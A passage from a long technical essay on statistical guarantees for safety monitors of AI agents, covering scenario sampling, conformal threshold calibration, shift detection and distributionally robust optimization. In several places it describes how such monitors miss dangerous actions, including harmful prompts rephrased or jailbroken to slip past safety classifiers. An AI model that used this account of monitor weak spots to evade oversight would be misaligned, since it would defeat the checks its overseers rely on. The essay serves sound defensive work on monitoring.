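Choi and colleagues use the light-tailed law to reduce the number of samples. For a single margin with r = 1, their method amounts to taking a smaller sample, finding the largest disturbance in it and multiplying that by a factor s greater than 1. If z exceeds m/s with probability α^(1/s^b), it exceeds m with probability α. The sample only has to certify the first of these rates, which is higher and so needs fewer draws:

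N ≥ (2/α^(1/s^b))(ln(1/κ) + n).

With α = 0.001, κ = 0.01, b = 2 and s = 1.2, the designer needs 1,359 draws instead of 11,211. In tests on an investment portfolio and a structural column, with α between 0.00001 and 0.001, the estimated failure rates stayed below their targets. The decisions were somewhat more cautious than those from the ordinary scenario method.

The guarantee holds only in the limit of small α. For any δ above zero, the failure rate is below α^(1−δ) once α is small enough. Choi and colleagues consider the difference between this bound and α negligible in practice, but when α is one in 100,000 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about three times α.

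More importantly, their assumption excludes power-law tails. Suppose a designer assumes b = 2 but the disturbances follow a Pareto distribution with γ = 2. Multiplying the margin by 1.2 then divides the failure rate by only 1.44. With the 1,359 draws above, the chance that the monitor exceeds its permitted rate is 14%, although κ was set at 1%. If the target is one in 100,000, the formula requires about 33,000 draws, and that chance rises to 62%.

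*Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart, 2020) gives a different way to save samples when the tail is a power law. Its method constructs a region that contains all the failures of every decision worth considering and has probability at most a constant M times α, then draws samples only from that region. Inside the region, the tolerable failure rate is at least 1/M, so the required number of samples does not grow as α shrinks. In an example with 15 variables and α = 0.001, the method needed about 2,000 samples, compared with more than 200,000 under the original formula.

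This works when a model can generate extreme cases on demand. A company with only a log of real incidents would have to wait for enough of them to fall in the region, so the total number of incidents it needs to log would still grow as α shrinks.

### A small rate over a long run

If an agent fails with probability 0.0001 at each step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is

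1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Teuwen and colleagues use the reverse calculation. To keep the probability of failure over T steps below ε, a designer can limit the probability of failure at each step to 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/T). If ε is 1% and T is 10,000, the limit is about one in a million per step.

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent. Without that assumption, the share of runs containing a failure could be as low as one in 10,000, if the runs that failed did so at every step, or as high as 100%, if no run failed more than once. The limit of one in a million per step is safer to rely on, because it keeps the probability of any failure in a 10,000-step run to at most 1%, whether or not failures are independent.

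Reaching that limit may be difficult. Certifying it directly with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million cases without a failure. Reducing the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million requires a margin 1.5 times as large if the tail is exponential, but 10 times as large if it is Pareto with γ = 2.

A designer can put the chance constraint on the whole run instead of calculating the run's risk from a per-step rate. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for vehicles, with an extra allowance for errors in the assumed distribution. Its filter simulates many complete trajectories in which the vehicle follows its normal controller for a while and then switches to a backup. The filter counts the failures and chooses the latest switching time whose failure probability is acceptably low. The backup must also be able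 to keep the vehicle in a known safe region afterwards. If the overall limit is 1% and the backup can fail with probability 0.5%, the simulated part is allowed a failure probability of about 0.5%.

This accounts for dependence between steps if the simulator reproduces it. But the filter repeats the calculation at every step, and its statistical confidence applies to each certificate separately, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can also grow over a long run.

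### How bad a failure is

A chance constraint counts failures but ignores their size. An agent that overdraws an account by $4 and one that overdraws it by $4 million each count as one failure. Optimization can make the problem worse, because once the optimizer assigns a case to the fraction α that may fail, the constraint does not limit the damage in that case.

The usual reply is to require that the tail average, the mean of g over its worst fraction α of outcomes, be at most zero. Larger failures then count for more. The tail average is never lower than the quantile, so any decision that meets this requirement also meets the chance constraint. If g is convex in x, the new problem is also convex and much easier to solve.

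For the monitor, the margin must now equal the tail average of z instead of its quantile. With an exponential tail, this adds 14% to the margin at α = 0.001 and 7% at α = 0.000001. With a Pareto tail, it multiplies the margin by γ/(γ − 1), however small α is.

The same pattern holds more generally. In *Optimization Under Rare Events*, Blanchet and colleagues prove that the tail-average solution earns the full optimal profit in the limit under light tails, but only a fraction 1 − 1/γ of it under power laws, because overshoots there remain large relative to the threshold. Deo and Murthy find that costs rise by a factor of (1 − 1/γ)^(−r) in their wider class of problems. In one of their supply examples, the tail average raised capacities by about 12% with light-tailed demand and 93% with Pareto demand. A designer who only wants to meet α and uses the tail average for convenience can avoid most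 of this extra cost. Deo and Murthy scale the solution back until its failure rate rises to α, and prove that the result is nearly optimal when α is small.

The objection to chance constraints is sound when damage grows with the overshoot. This is true of overspending and data leaks, but not of a deleted database. Heavy tails also limit how much it helps to constrain the tail average instead. With γ = 1.5, doing so triples the margin but reduces the expected overshoot per case by only 42%, because the remaining failures overshoot by more.

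If γ is 1 or less, the tail average of z is infinite and no margin satisfies the constraint on it. A chance constraint can still be met, but it doesn't limit the size of the losses, which have no finite mean. The designer then has to cap the damage directly, for example by giving the agent a prepaid account that declines any charge above its balance.

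## Setting a monitor's threshold from labelled examples

A team that already has a scoring monitor usually only needs to choose its threshold τ. Conformal calibration picks τ from labelled examples so that the probability of a miss stays within a chosen limit. The method belongs to conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. Like the scenario method, it relies on past cases and assumes nothing about the tail, but it does not require the cases to be independent.

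### From ranked scores to a miss bound

The team collects n actions that reviewers have confirmed as dangerous, none of which it used to build the monitor. It freezes the monitor, scores all n actions and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then sets τ to the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 dangerous actions and α = 5%, k is 5, so the monitor raises an alarm on any new action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example.

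The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that someone could shuffle the calibration cases and the deployment cases together without changing their joint distribution. If this holds for the 99 examples and the next dangerous action, the new action is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The monitor misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of the other 99, which means that its rank is 5 or lower. In general,

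P(miss) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and ties between scores can only make the probability smaller.

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it still holds when the tails are heavy. Suppose every dangerous action would normally score s, and the disturbances that lower the score follow a Pareto distribution with γ = 0.5, which has no finite mean. Replacing each disturbance with its logarithm gives a shifted exponential distribution, which has a light tail. The scores keep the same order, so the calibrated monitor misses the same actions in both cases.

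The tail does affect how much margin a given miss rate requires, as with any chance constraint. In this example, cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% means putting τ 100 times as far below s.

### Targets too small for the sample

The lowest rank is 1, so n dangerous examples cannot support a target below 1/(n + 1). The 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test, for example, could not support a target below 1.9%. For a smaller target k is zero, so no example can supply the threshold and the filter has to block everything. The guarantee still holds because the filter misses nothing, but the agent can no longer do any work. This is another form of the 1/N barrier from the previous section.

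Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies conformal calibration to filters for agents that send emails, move money and edit files. The aim is to keep the probability that the filter misses any dangerous proposal in a run of H steps to at most δ. The designer calibrates the filter so that it lets a dangerous proposal through with probability at most δ/H. The probability of a miss at each step is the probability that the agent proposes something dangerous times the probability that the filter then lets it through. The first factor is at most 1 and the second averages at most δ/H, so the miss probabilities add up to at most δ over H steps. The steps may depend on one another, but the dangerous proposals have to be exchangeable with the calibration examples.

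For a run of H steps, splitting the risk this way takes at least H/δ − 1 dangerous examples. A run of 50 steps with δ = 5% needs 999, and a run of 10,000 steps with δ = 1% needs almost a million.

This is often far too strict, because the bound allows for the agent proposing a dangerous action at every step. If the agent proposes one dangerous action in every 100 runs on average, a miss rate of 5% keeps the risk per run to 0.05%. To rely on that higher miss rate, the designer would have to know how often the agent proposes dangerous actions, and that frequency can change once the filter starts blocking them.

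Ray also gives a version that avoids dividing by H. It ranks whole recorded runs by the lowest score of any dangerous action in each, and counts runs with no dangerous actions as having no misses. Nineteen runs of any length are then enough for δ = 5%. This version requires the stronger assumption that the runs are exchangeable. Its limit also applies to all runs, including harmless ones, so if only 1% of runs contain a dangerous action, a filter that never blocks anything meets a 5% limit.

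Ray tested calibration on small samples by having 23 AI judges score 97 harmless and 35 dangerous instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The test repeatedly split the instructions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to measure errors. With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything. A perfect judge would have had the same result, because each half contained only 17 or 18 dangerous instructions, and 1/(n + 1) is above 5% when n is that small.

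With a target miss rate of 10%, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the dangerous instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. For samples of this size, a 10% target puts the threshold at the lowest calibration score, so one dangerous instruction that looks harmless can determine how much the filter blocks. With a 20% target, the judge missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that the judge met the target.

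More labelled examples would reduce sampling error, but they would not make the judge better at telling dangerous instructions from harmless ones. Given a random dangerous instruction and a random harmless one, this judge scored the dangerous one higher about 81% of the time. Calibrating the threshold only selects a point on the judge's existing tradeoff between misses and false blocks. Ray uses a classical result of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson to show that no rule using the same information can beat the best available tradeoff.

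### What the average leaves open

The conformal bound is marginal, meaning it averages over both dangerous cases and the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The team has only one calibration set, and the monitor calibrated on it may have a miss rate higher than α.

If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. The monitor's true miss rate exceeds 5% exactly when fewer than k of the 99 examples fall in the lowest 5% of the distribution.

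| Threshold set at (99 examples) | Average miss rate | Chance that this monitor misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-lowest score | 5% | 44% |
| Third-lowest score | 3% | 12% |
| Second-lowest score | 2% | 4% |
| Lowest score | 1% | 0.6% |

A team that wants assurance about its own monitor should therefore use a lower rank than the standard method gives. The last row shows the scenario method.

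In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this spread for a phishing and spam filter. They calibrated it on legitimate emails, so their guarantee limits false blocks instead of misses, but the proof is the same with the two classes swapped. For the language model BERT and a target of 1%, calibration sets of 100 emails gave an average false-block rate of 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so the rate must have exceeded the target for some sets. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

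The results also show why people use the method. With a threshold tuned in the ordinary way on a validation set, the Claude Sonnet 4 filter blocked 4.0% of legitimate emails, against a target of 1%. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of unwanted emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the catch rate fell much further, from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the model gave only ten distinct scores and the nearest threshold that met the target was much stricter than necessary. Averaging three runs of the model produced finer scores and raised the catch rate to 73.2%.

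A marginal bound also does not guarantee a low miss rate for each kind of case. Suppose 90% of dangerous actions are deletions and 10% are data leaks. A monitor that catches every deletion and misses half of the leaks has an overall miss rate of 5%. The team can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind if it can tell them apart before deciding, but each kind then needs its own examples. Ten kinds of action and a 1% target require at least 990 labelled cases in total.

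### When the cases change

Exchangeability can fail without an opponent if the calibration examples come from a different source than the data the monitor is used on. Bista and colleagues calibrated filters on legitimate emails from one public archive and tested them on another, again targeting a 1% false-block rate. When calibrated on Enron emails and tested on SpamAssassin emails, BERT had a false-block rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin. When calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, GPT-4o had a rate of 1.7%, compared with 0.1% when both sets came from Enron. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in both directions.

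Li (2026) tested much more severe shifts than these in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. The agents in that paper classify network traffic as normal or as one of four types of attack. Each agent gives a prediction set, which contains every label whose probability passes a calibrated cutoff. The set should include the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. When the calibration and test data came from the same dataset, the first stage left out the correct label in about 3% to 5% of cases.

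Li then moved six models between two datasets, in both directions, without recalibrating them. In all 12 tests, the correct label was missing from all 2,000 prediction sets, and between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. Two of the models still ranked the correct label first in more than three quarters of cases in one direction. They had been almost certain about familiar traffic, which made the calibrated cutoff extremely high, and they were less certain about unfamiliar traffic. In one test, a label needed a probability of 98.8% to enter the set, and no correct label got above 86.6%.

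An agent can detect an empty set and stop, even without knowing the correct answer. A monitor with a single threshold has no such warning sign, so it can't distinguish a new kind of dangerous action that scores low from harmless actions with similar scores.

The error rate can still be bounded if cases change only slightly between calibration and deployment. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the calibration and deployment distributions are at most ε apart by this measure, a filter calibrated to an error rate of α has an error rate of at most α + ε in deployment. A filter calibrated to 1% could therefore have an error rate of up to 6% if ε is 5%. The bound is useful only if someone can justify a value for ε, and ε must be very small to limit rare errors.

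### Detecting a change without labels

One response to these failures is to watch for distribution shift and stop relying on the old threshold when it appears. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a detector that needs no labels. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with reference scores from normal traffic and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds a limit.

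Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from a new source, most of them harmful. Every stream eventually set off the alarm. In 86.8% of the tests, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The averages for different classifiers and types of change ranged from 24 to 94.

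Forty prompts is fast for a statistical test, but the monitor can easily make a harmful miss before the test is done. If it has a 5% chance of missing each new dangerous prompt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in 40 is 87%. With a 2% miss rate, the chance is still 55%.

The delay is longer when new prompts arrive among normal ones. In a simulation by Leong, the same kind of detector needed new prompts to make up about 20% of the traffic to detect the change reliably, and then took about 365 prompts, about 73 of them new. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share after about 930 prompts, about 37 of them new. However, CUSUM's false alarms on mixed harmless traffic are unresolved. It raised an alarm on every stream in one run, but on only about 6% or 7% of streams in another.

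Most agents propose dangerous actions far less often than that. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, it takes about 400,000 actions to see 40 new dangerous ones, and a window of 100 actions usually contains none. The dangerous cases could change completely while the overall distribution of scores stayed practically the same. This kind of detector protects against broad changes in traffic, but the miss bound depends on the rare dangerous cases.

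False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold using representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

An alarm also does not provide a new threshold. One way to set one without labelling new traffic is to give more weight to old calibration examples that resemble that traffic, as estimated by a simple classifier. For three of the four safety classifiers, the simple classifier separated old examples from new ones perfectly, so all old examples received the same minimal weight and reweighting had almost no effect. When harmful prompts were rephrased, the share of ShieldGemma's prediction sets that contained the correct label fell from 91.5% to 19%, and reweighting raised it by only half a percentage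 point.

Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions helped on another shift, to jailbreak prompts from public collections, where ShieldGemma's coverage rose from 69.0% to 89.5%, close to the 90% target. But the method only reweights examples the team already has, so it cannot account for a kind of danger missing from them.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, drops exchangeability and learns from mistakes. In a simple version for a monitor, the threshold moves after every dangerous action. It rises by ηα if the monitor caught the action and falls by η(1 − α) if the monitor missed it, where η is a small step size. Adding up the changes over T dangerous actions gives

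misses/T = α + (starting threshold − final threshold)/(ηT).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the monitor cannot miss anything once the threshold is at or below zero, so the threshold never falls below −η. With a starting threshold of 0.5 and η = 0.05, the monitor therefore misses at most αT + 11 dangerous actions. This bound holds for any sequence of dangerous actions, even one an opponent picks step by step.

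The 11 extra misses may all come in a row at the start. That might be acceptable for small overspends, since the average eventually returns to the target, but a better average later does not restore a deleted database. Khosravi and Huo (2026) make the same objection in *Conformal Selective Acting*. Their example is a hospital whose contract limits an AI assistant's error rate at every moment, so a good long-run average cannot undo an early cluster of errors.

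The method also requires a record of every dangerous action, including those the monitor missed. Someone may discover a deleted database within minutes, but a data leak can stay hidden for months.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that reduces the need for labels. For each case, the algorithm either outputs a prediction set or requests the correct label, and it receives no feedback on whether the sets it outputs are right. In tests on safety prompts, including harmful requests rewritten to avoid detection, it requested labels for about 5% of the prompts. At similar coverage, its prediction sets were somewhat larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which received every label.

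Their theorem holds for any sequence of T cases that does not react to the algorithm's choices. If the algorithm chooses among K thresholds, its expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where β is a setting between 0 and 1. With the 32 thresholds and 8,584 ordinary prompts of their comparison, the subtracted term is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 105 million cases. Coverage in the tests was above the bound, but the guarantee is far too weak for a monitor that must rarely miss. And since the algorithm picks its questions at random, the first dangerous case of a new kind has only about a 5% chance of being one that it asks about.

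### Blocking until there is evidence

Khosravi and Huo's system instead withholds all of a model's outputs until there is evidence that some threshold is safe. An automatic checker, such as a program that verifies a drug dose, marks every output as a pass or a failure, including the withheld ones.

For each candidate threshold, the system keeps a running product that starts at 1. Whenever an output would have passed that threshold, the system multiplies the product by 1 + λα if the checker accepts the output and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it rejects it. The number λ works like the size of a bet and must be fixed before the verdict. If the true failure rate is α or higher, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the product does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The system certifies the threshold when the product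 reaches 1/δ. It can check after every output without weakening the guarantee, and methods with this property are called anytime-valid.

With α and δ both at 1%, one candidate threshold and no failures, the largest permitted bet leads to certification after 459 outputs, the same number that a fixed-sample test needs. But with that bet, a single failure reduces the product to zero permanently. Khosravi and Huo's betting rule is more cautious and would take about 45,000 outputs at these settings. It needs far fewer when the error budget is large and the actual failure rate is well below it.

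Their experiments used budgets of that kind, between 5% and 30%. In 480 streams from eight question-answering benchmarks, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the limit. At the budgets they chose for their main comparison, the system released between 29% and 72% of the answers. They also reordered two of the benchmarks to create 160 streams with abrupt shifts. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit in 135 of these, though it only guarantees a long-run average. The new system never exceeded it, but it released no answers in nine of the 16 test conditions.

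The theorem behind the system assumes that the failure rate does not fall as the threshold becomes more permissive, and that any drift between restarts stays within a stated budget. It also allows the observed failure rate to exceed α by an amount that shrinks as more outputs are released, so its protection is weakest at the beginning.

The checker is the harder requirement to meet for an AI agent. If a reliable checker can judge each action before it takes effect, the operator can block every action that fails. The method is useful when the verdict comes too late or is impractical to obtain every time. But people often learn whether an action was dangerous only by letting it happen, so they never find out about the actions the system withholds.

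Where verdicts on withheld actions are available, this is the only one of these replies that offers protection before the first costly miss. The protection weakens once the system has certified a threshold, because a new kind of dangerous action can then get through, and after a long run without failures the product may be so large that it takes many misses to bring it down. Khosravi and Huo also describe a version that restarts its tests at set times, which limits how long an outdated certificate can last. After each restart, the agent has to wait again until the system has enough evidence to let it act.

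## The third view: guard against a set of distributions

A chance constraint refers to a single distribution of disturbances, and designers rarely know exactly which one they face. But they usually have a log of past disturbances, which makes some distributions much more plausible than others. Planning for the worst disturbance in a bounded set would ignore that information. Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise between the two. The designer collects the plausible distributions in an ambiguity set and chooses the decision x that minimizes

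the largest value of E_Q[ℓ(x, z)] over all distributions Q in the set,

where ℓ(x, z) is the loss when decision x meets disturbance z.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined only by those two values always includes some distributions that a long log would rule out. Later researchers therefore built sets of distributions close to the data.

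*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for guarding against a set of distributions. One is the optimizer's curse. Suppose a team tries 50 versions of a monitor on the same log and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. The winner was probably a bit lucky, so its loss will tend to be higher in deployment than on the log. Another is that a log contains no events that have not happened yet. If a team optimizes against the log alone, a disturbance twice as large as any recorded one has no effect on the decision, however much damage it would do.

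### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. Moving a share q of the probability over a distance t counts as q·t.

Suppose under distribution P, a disturbance lowers a monitor's score by 2 points with probability 0.9 and by 6 points with probability 0.1. Under Q, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The smallest change that turns P into Q moves 0.1 of the probability from 2 points to 6, so the distance between them is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points.

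That is the distance of order 1. The general version, of order p, is

W_p(P, Q) = (smallest possible value of E[|z − z′|^p])^(1/p),

where z follows P, z′ follows Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. In the example, the distance of order 2 is √(0.1 × 4²), or about 1.26 points. Higher orders make long moves more expensive.

A Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of a central one. The usual centre is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N logged disturbances a probability of 1/N. In a ball of order p, a share q of the probability can move as far as δ/q^(1/p). If the radius is 1 point and the order is 1, 1% of the probability can move 100 points and 0.01% can move 10,000 points. If the order is 2, the same shares can move only 10 and 100 points respectively.

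As p goes to infinity, this limit approaches δ for every share, so no part of the probability can move further than δ. *Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt, 2019) uses this kind of ball. Guarding against it amounts to drawing a bounded uncertainty set of radius δ around each logged disturbance and averaging the worst losses in these sets. If the log has a single entry, this is the same as covering one bounded set. If it has 1,000 entries and three of them are less than δ below the margin, the worst miss rate in the ball is 0.3%.

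A designer may also need to rule out impossible values. In one example, the disturbances are the capacities of links in a supply network. If a logged capacity is zero, any positive radius allows it to become negative, and the problem has no solution unless the designer restricts the support to capacities of zero or more.

### Finding the worst distribution

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a designer doesn't have to search through them. For a fixed decision and under mild conditions on the loss, the worst expected loss in the ball equals the smallest value, over all c ≥ 0, of

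c·δ^p + (1/N) Σᵢ max_z [ℓ(z) − c·|z − zᵢ|^p].

The number c is the penalty rate for moving probability. An imagined opponent moves each logged disturbance zᵢ to the position z that maximizes the bracket, which is the loss at z minus the penalty for the move. The sum averages these maxima over the log. The first term is the penalty, at rate c, for using the whole transport budget δ^p. Raising c increases the first term and reduces the second, because the opponent gains less from long moves.

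No distribution in the ball can have an expected loss above this value. If Q is in the ball, some plan reaches it within the budget. For any c, the expected loss under Q equals the average of ℓ(z) − c·|z − zᵢ|^p plus c times the average of |z − zᵢ|^p. The first average is at most the sum in the formula, and the second is at most δ^p. The harder part of the proof shows that some distributions in the ball come arbitrarily close to the bound. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) points out that the problem then has only one unknown number, as long as the designer can calculate the inner maximum.

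Suppose the loss is the overshoot past the margin m (z − m when z exceeds m, and zero otherwise) and every logged disturbance is zero. With order 1 and no limit on the support, any penalty multiplier below 1 makes the inner maximum infinite, because the loss grows faster than the penalty for the move. A multiplier of 1 or more makes it zero. The best multiplier is therefore 1, and the worst expected overshoot per case is δ.

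This answer doesn't depend on m, so widening the margin doesn't reduce the worst expected overshoot. However wide the margin is, the opponent can move a tiny amount of probability far beyond it. If a disturbance can be no larger than b, the worst expected overshoot falls to δ(b − m)/b, which shrinks as the margin widens. A wider margin also helps in a ball of order 2, where the worst expected overshoot is δ²/(4m) for any δ below 2m.

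The order of the Wasserstein distance also has to suit the loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, give an example in which the loss is z² and the distribution at the centre of the ball puts all its probability at zero. Moving a share δ/t of that probability over a distance t gives a distribution at order-1 distance δ from the centre, with an expected loss of δt. Since t has no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss in a ball of order 1 is infinite, however small the radius. If damage grows with the square of the disturbance, the designer needs a ball of order 2 or higher, or a limit on the support.

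### How large the radius has to be

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also show how to choose δ so that a ball of order 1 contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − κ. They assume that the logged disturbances are independent draws from the distribution the system will face, and that for some exponent a above 1,

E[exp(|z|^a)] is finite.

This is a strict light-tail assumption. Any bounded disturbance satisfies it, and so does a normal distribution, with a < 2. Exponential and power-law distributions don't, because exp(z^a) grows faster than their tails fall.

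The radius comes from a theorem in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013). Suppose that each disturbance consists of d numbers, such as the errors of d separate checks. Under the light-tail assumption, and for δ up to 1, the probability that the true distribution lies at distance δ or more from the log is at most

c₁·exp(−c₂Nδ^max(d, 2)),

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, d and the value of the expectation above. (The case d = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) Setting this equal to κ and solving for δ gives

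δ = (ln(c₁/κ)/(c₂N))^(1/max(d, 2))

when N is at least ln(c₁/κ)/c₂. For smaller N, the exponent is 1/a.

If the ball contains the true distribution, a decision's true expected loss cannot exceed its worst expected loss over the ball. So with probability at least 1 − κ, the chosen decision's expected loss is no higher than the worst case the designer calculated. The bound holds for every decision at once, so it still holds after the team compares 50 monitors and picks the best.

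Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, apply the method to classifiers, which do much the same job as a monitor with a threshold. Their distance gives a separate weight to changing an example's label, which a designer can set low if they suspect that reviewers mislabelled some actions. Linear programs then give upper and lower limits on the classifier's error rate, and took 0.05 seconds to solve with 1,000 examples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call the light-tail assumption restrictive but seemingly unavoidable for a guarantee of this kind.

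The formula is difficult to use in practice. To calculate c₁ and c₂, the designer needs a value for the expectation of exp(|z|^a), which depends heavily on disturbances too rare to be in the log. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the resulting radius larger than necessary, and recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or by resampling the log. Both methods reuse only the logged disturbances, so neither can reveal a tail beyond the largest of them.

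The radius also covers only sampling error. It shrinks to zero as the log grows, so it doesn't allow for a change in the distribution between logging and deployment. If the distribution may move by a distance of up to ρ, the designer can add ρ to the radius, by the triangle inequality. But the designer can't determine ρ from the log, just as they couldn't determine the total variation bound for a conformal filter from it.

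### The dimension problem

For a ball of order 1 with d above 2, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. With d = 10, that is 1,024 times, so a team with 1,000 logged cases would need about a million. For a general order p, with d above 2p, halving the transport budget δ^p takes 2^(d/p) times as much data.

The reason is that a finite log has to represent a continuous distribution. Halving the typical distance to the nearest logged point takes twice as many points in one dimension, four times as many in two, and 1,024 times as many in ten. Kuhn and colleagues call the problem fundamental, because the rate is essentially the best possible for a ball that has to contain the true distribution.

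This problem doesn't arise if the designer studies one finished monitor and records only z, the fall in its score. Then d is 1, and halving the radius takes four times as much data. A designer who wants to choose the weights of 100 separate checks needs a ball in 100 dimensions, and halving its radius would take about 10³⁰ times as much data.

### What heavy tails do to the ball

A ball of order p around a log contains only distributions with a finite p-th moment, meaning a finite value of E[|z|^p]. By the triangle inequality, every Q in the ball satisfies

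(E_Q[|z|^p])^(1/p) ≤ ((1/N) Σᵢ |zᵢ|^p)^(1/p) + δ.

The right-hand side is always finite, because a log is a finite list of numbers. A Pareto distribution with γ at or below p has an infinite p-th moment, so it lies outside every ball of order p, regardless of the radius or the length of the log.

| Order of the ball | How far 0.01% of the probability can move, δ = 1 point | Power laws outside every such ball |
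|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 points | γ ≤ 1 |
| 2 | 100 points | γ ≤ 2 |
| 4 | 10 points | γ ≤ 4 |
| Infinite | 1 point | all |

Designers therefore have to choose between excluding extreme disturbances and including the distributions that produce them. Excluding a distribution does no harm if damage grows like z² and γ is 2 or less, because the expected damage is then infinite and no finite bound on it could be correct. But if every miss does the same damage, the expected loss is finite for any γ, and a ball of order 2 excludes distributions that the designer may well have to face.

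The log may approach the true distribution very slowly, even when that distribution has a finite p-th moment. Van Parys and Zwart (2026) note in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* that a radius chosen to cover the true distribution can shrink arbitrarily slowly if the tail is heavy enough.

A one-dimensional example shows why. The distance of order 1 is then the area between the two tail curves. The log has no probability beyond its largest entry, so the distance is at least the area under the true tail from that point on. For N draws from a Pareto distribution, the largest is typically around x₀N^(1/γ). If γ is above 1, the area beyond it is

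x₀N^(−(1 − 1/γ))/(γ − 1).

Halving this area takes 2^(γ/(γ − 1)) times as much data, which is 8 times as much for γ = 1.5, 32 times for γ = 1.25 and 2,048 times for γ = 1.1. The factor grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a very heavy tail in one dimension can be as much of a problem as a light tail in ten dimensions.

Raising the confidence level also enlarges the radius more when the tail is heavy. In the light-tailed formula, κ appears only inside a logarithm. With a power law, one draw of size δN raises the log's average by δ, which puts the true distribution at a distance of roughly δ or more. The chance of such a draw is about N·P(z > δN). Keeping that chance below κ requires a radius that grows in proportion to κ^(−1/γ). With γ = 2, reducing κ from 1% to 0.01% makes the radius ten times as large.

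Guarantees are still possible under weaker assumptions. Dedecker and Merlevède (2018), in *Behavior of the empirical Wasserstein distance in R^d under moment conditions*, prove bounds that need only a finite moment of some order above p. For p = 1, any power law with γ above 1 qualifies. To compute a radius from these bounds, a designer still needs a numerical value for that moment, which is hard to estimate from a log of heavy-tailed disturbances.

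For many monitors, the light-tail assumption is less of a problem than this suggests. Disturbances to a score between 0 and 1 are bounded, so they satisfy the assumption. The assumption is still a problem when the designer wants to bound the average damage, measured in money lost or records leaked, and that damage has no upper limit.

### Balls that miss the true distribution

One reply is that the guarantee can hold even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. It only requires that, for the decisions under consideration, the worst expected loss in the ball be at least as high as the true expected loss. A much smaller ball may be enough.

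With a panel of 100 checks, the log may poorly represent how the 100 errors behave together, but the monitor uses only their weighted sum, a single number. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) proves guarantees for linear decisions like this one. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of 10³⁰ times. The results cover balls of every order and many measures of risk, including the tail average. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a result by Rui Gao that also avoids the dimension problem and does not require linear decisions.

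This convincingly answers the dimension problem, but it doesn't deal with heavy tails. According to Van Parys and Zwart, the statistical analysis of modern distributionally robust methods requires bounded support, light tails or a finite variance. The smaller radius also depends on the type of decision. If a team replaces the weighted sum with a language model that reads the whole action, the proof for linear decisions no longer applies.

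### Estimating a heavy-tailed average

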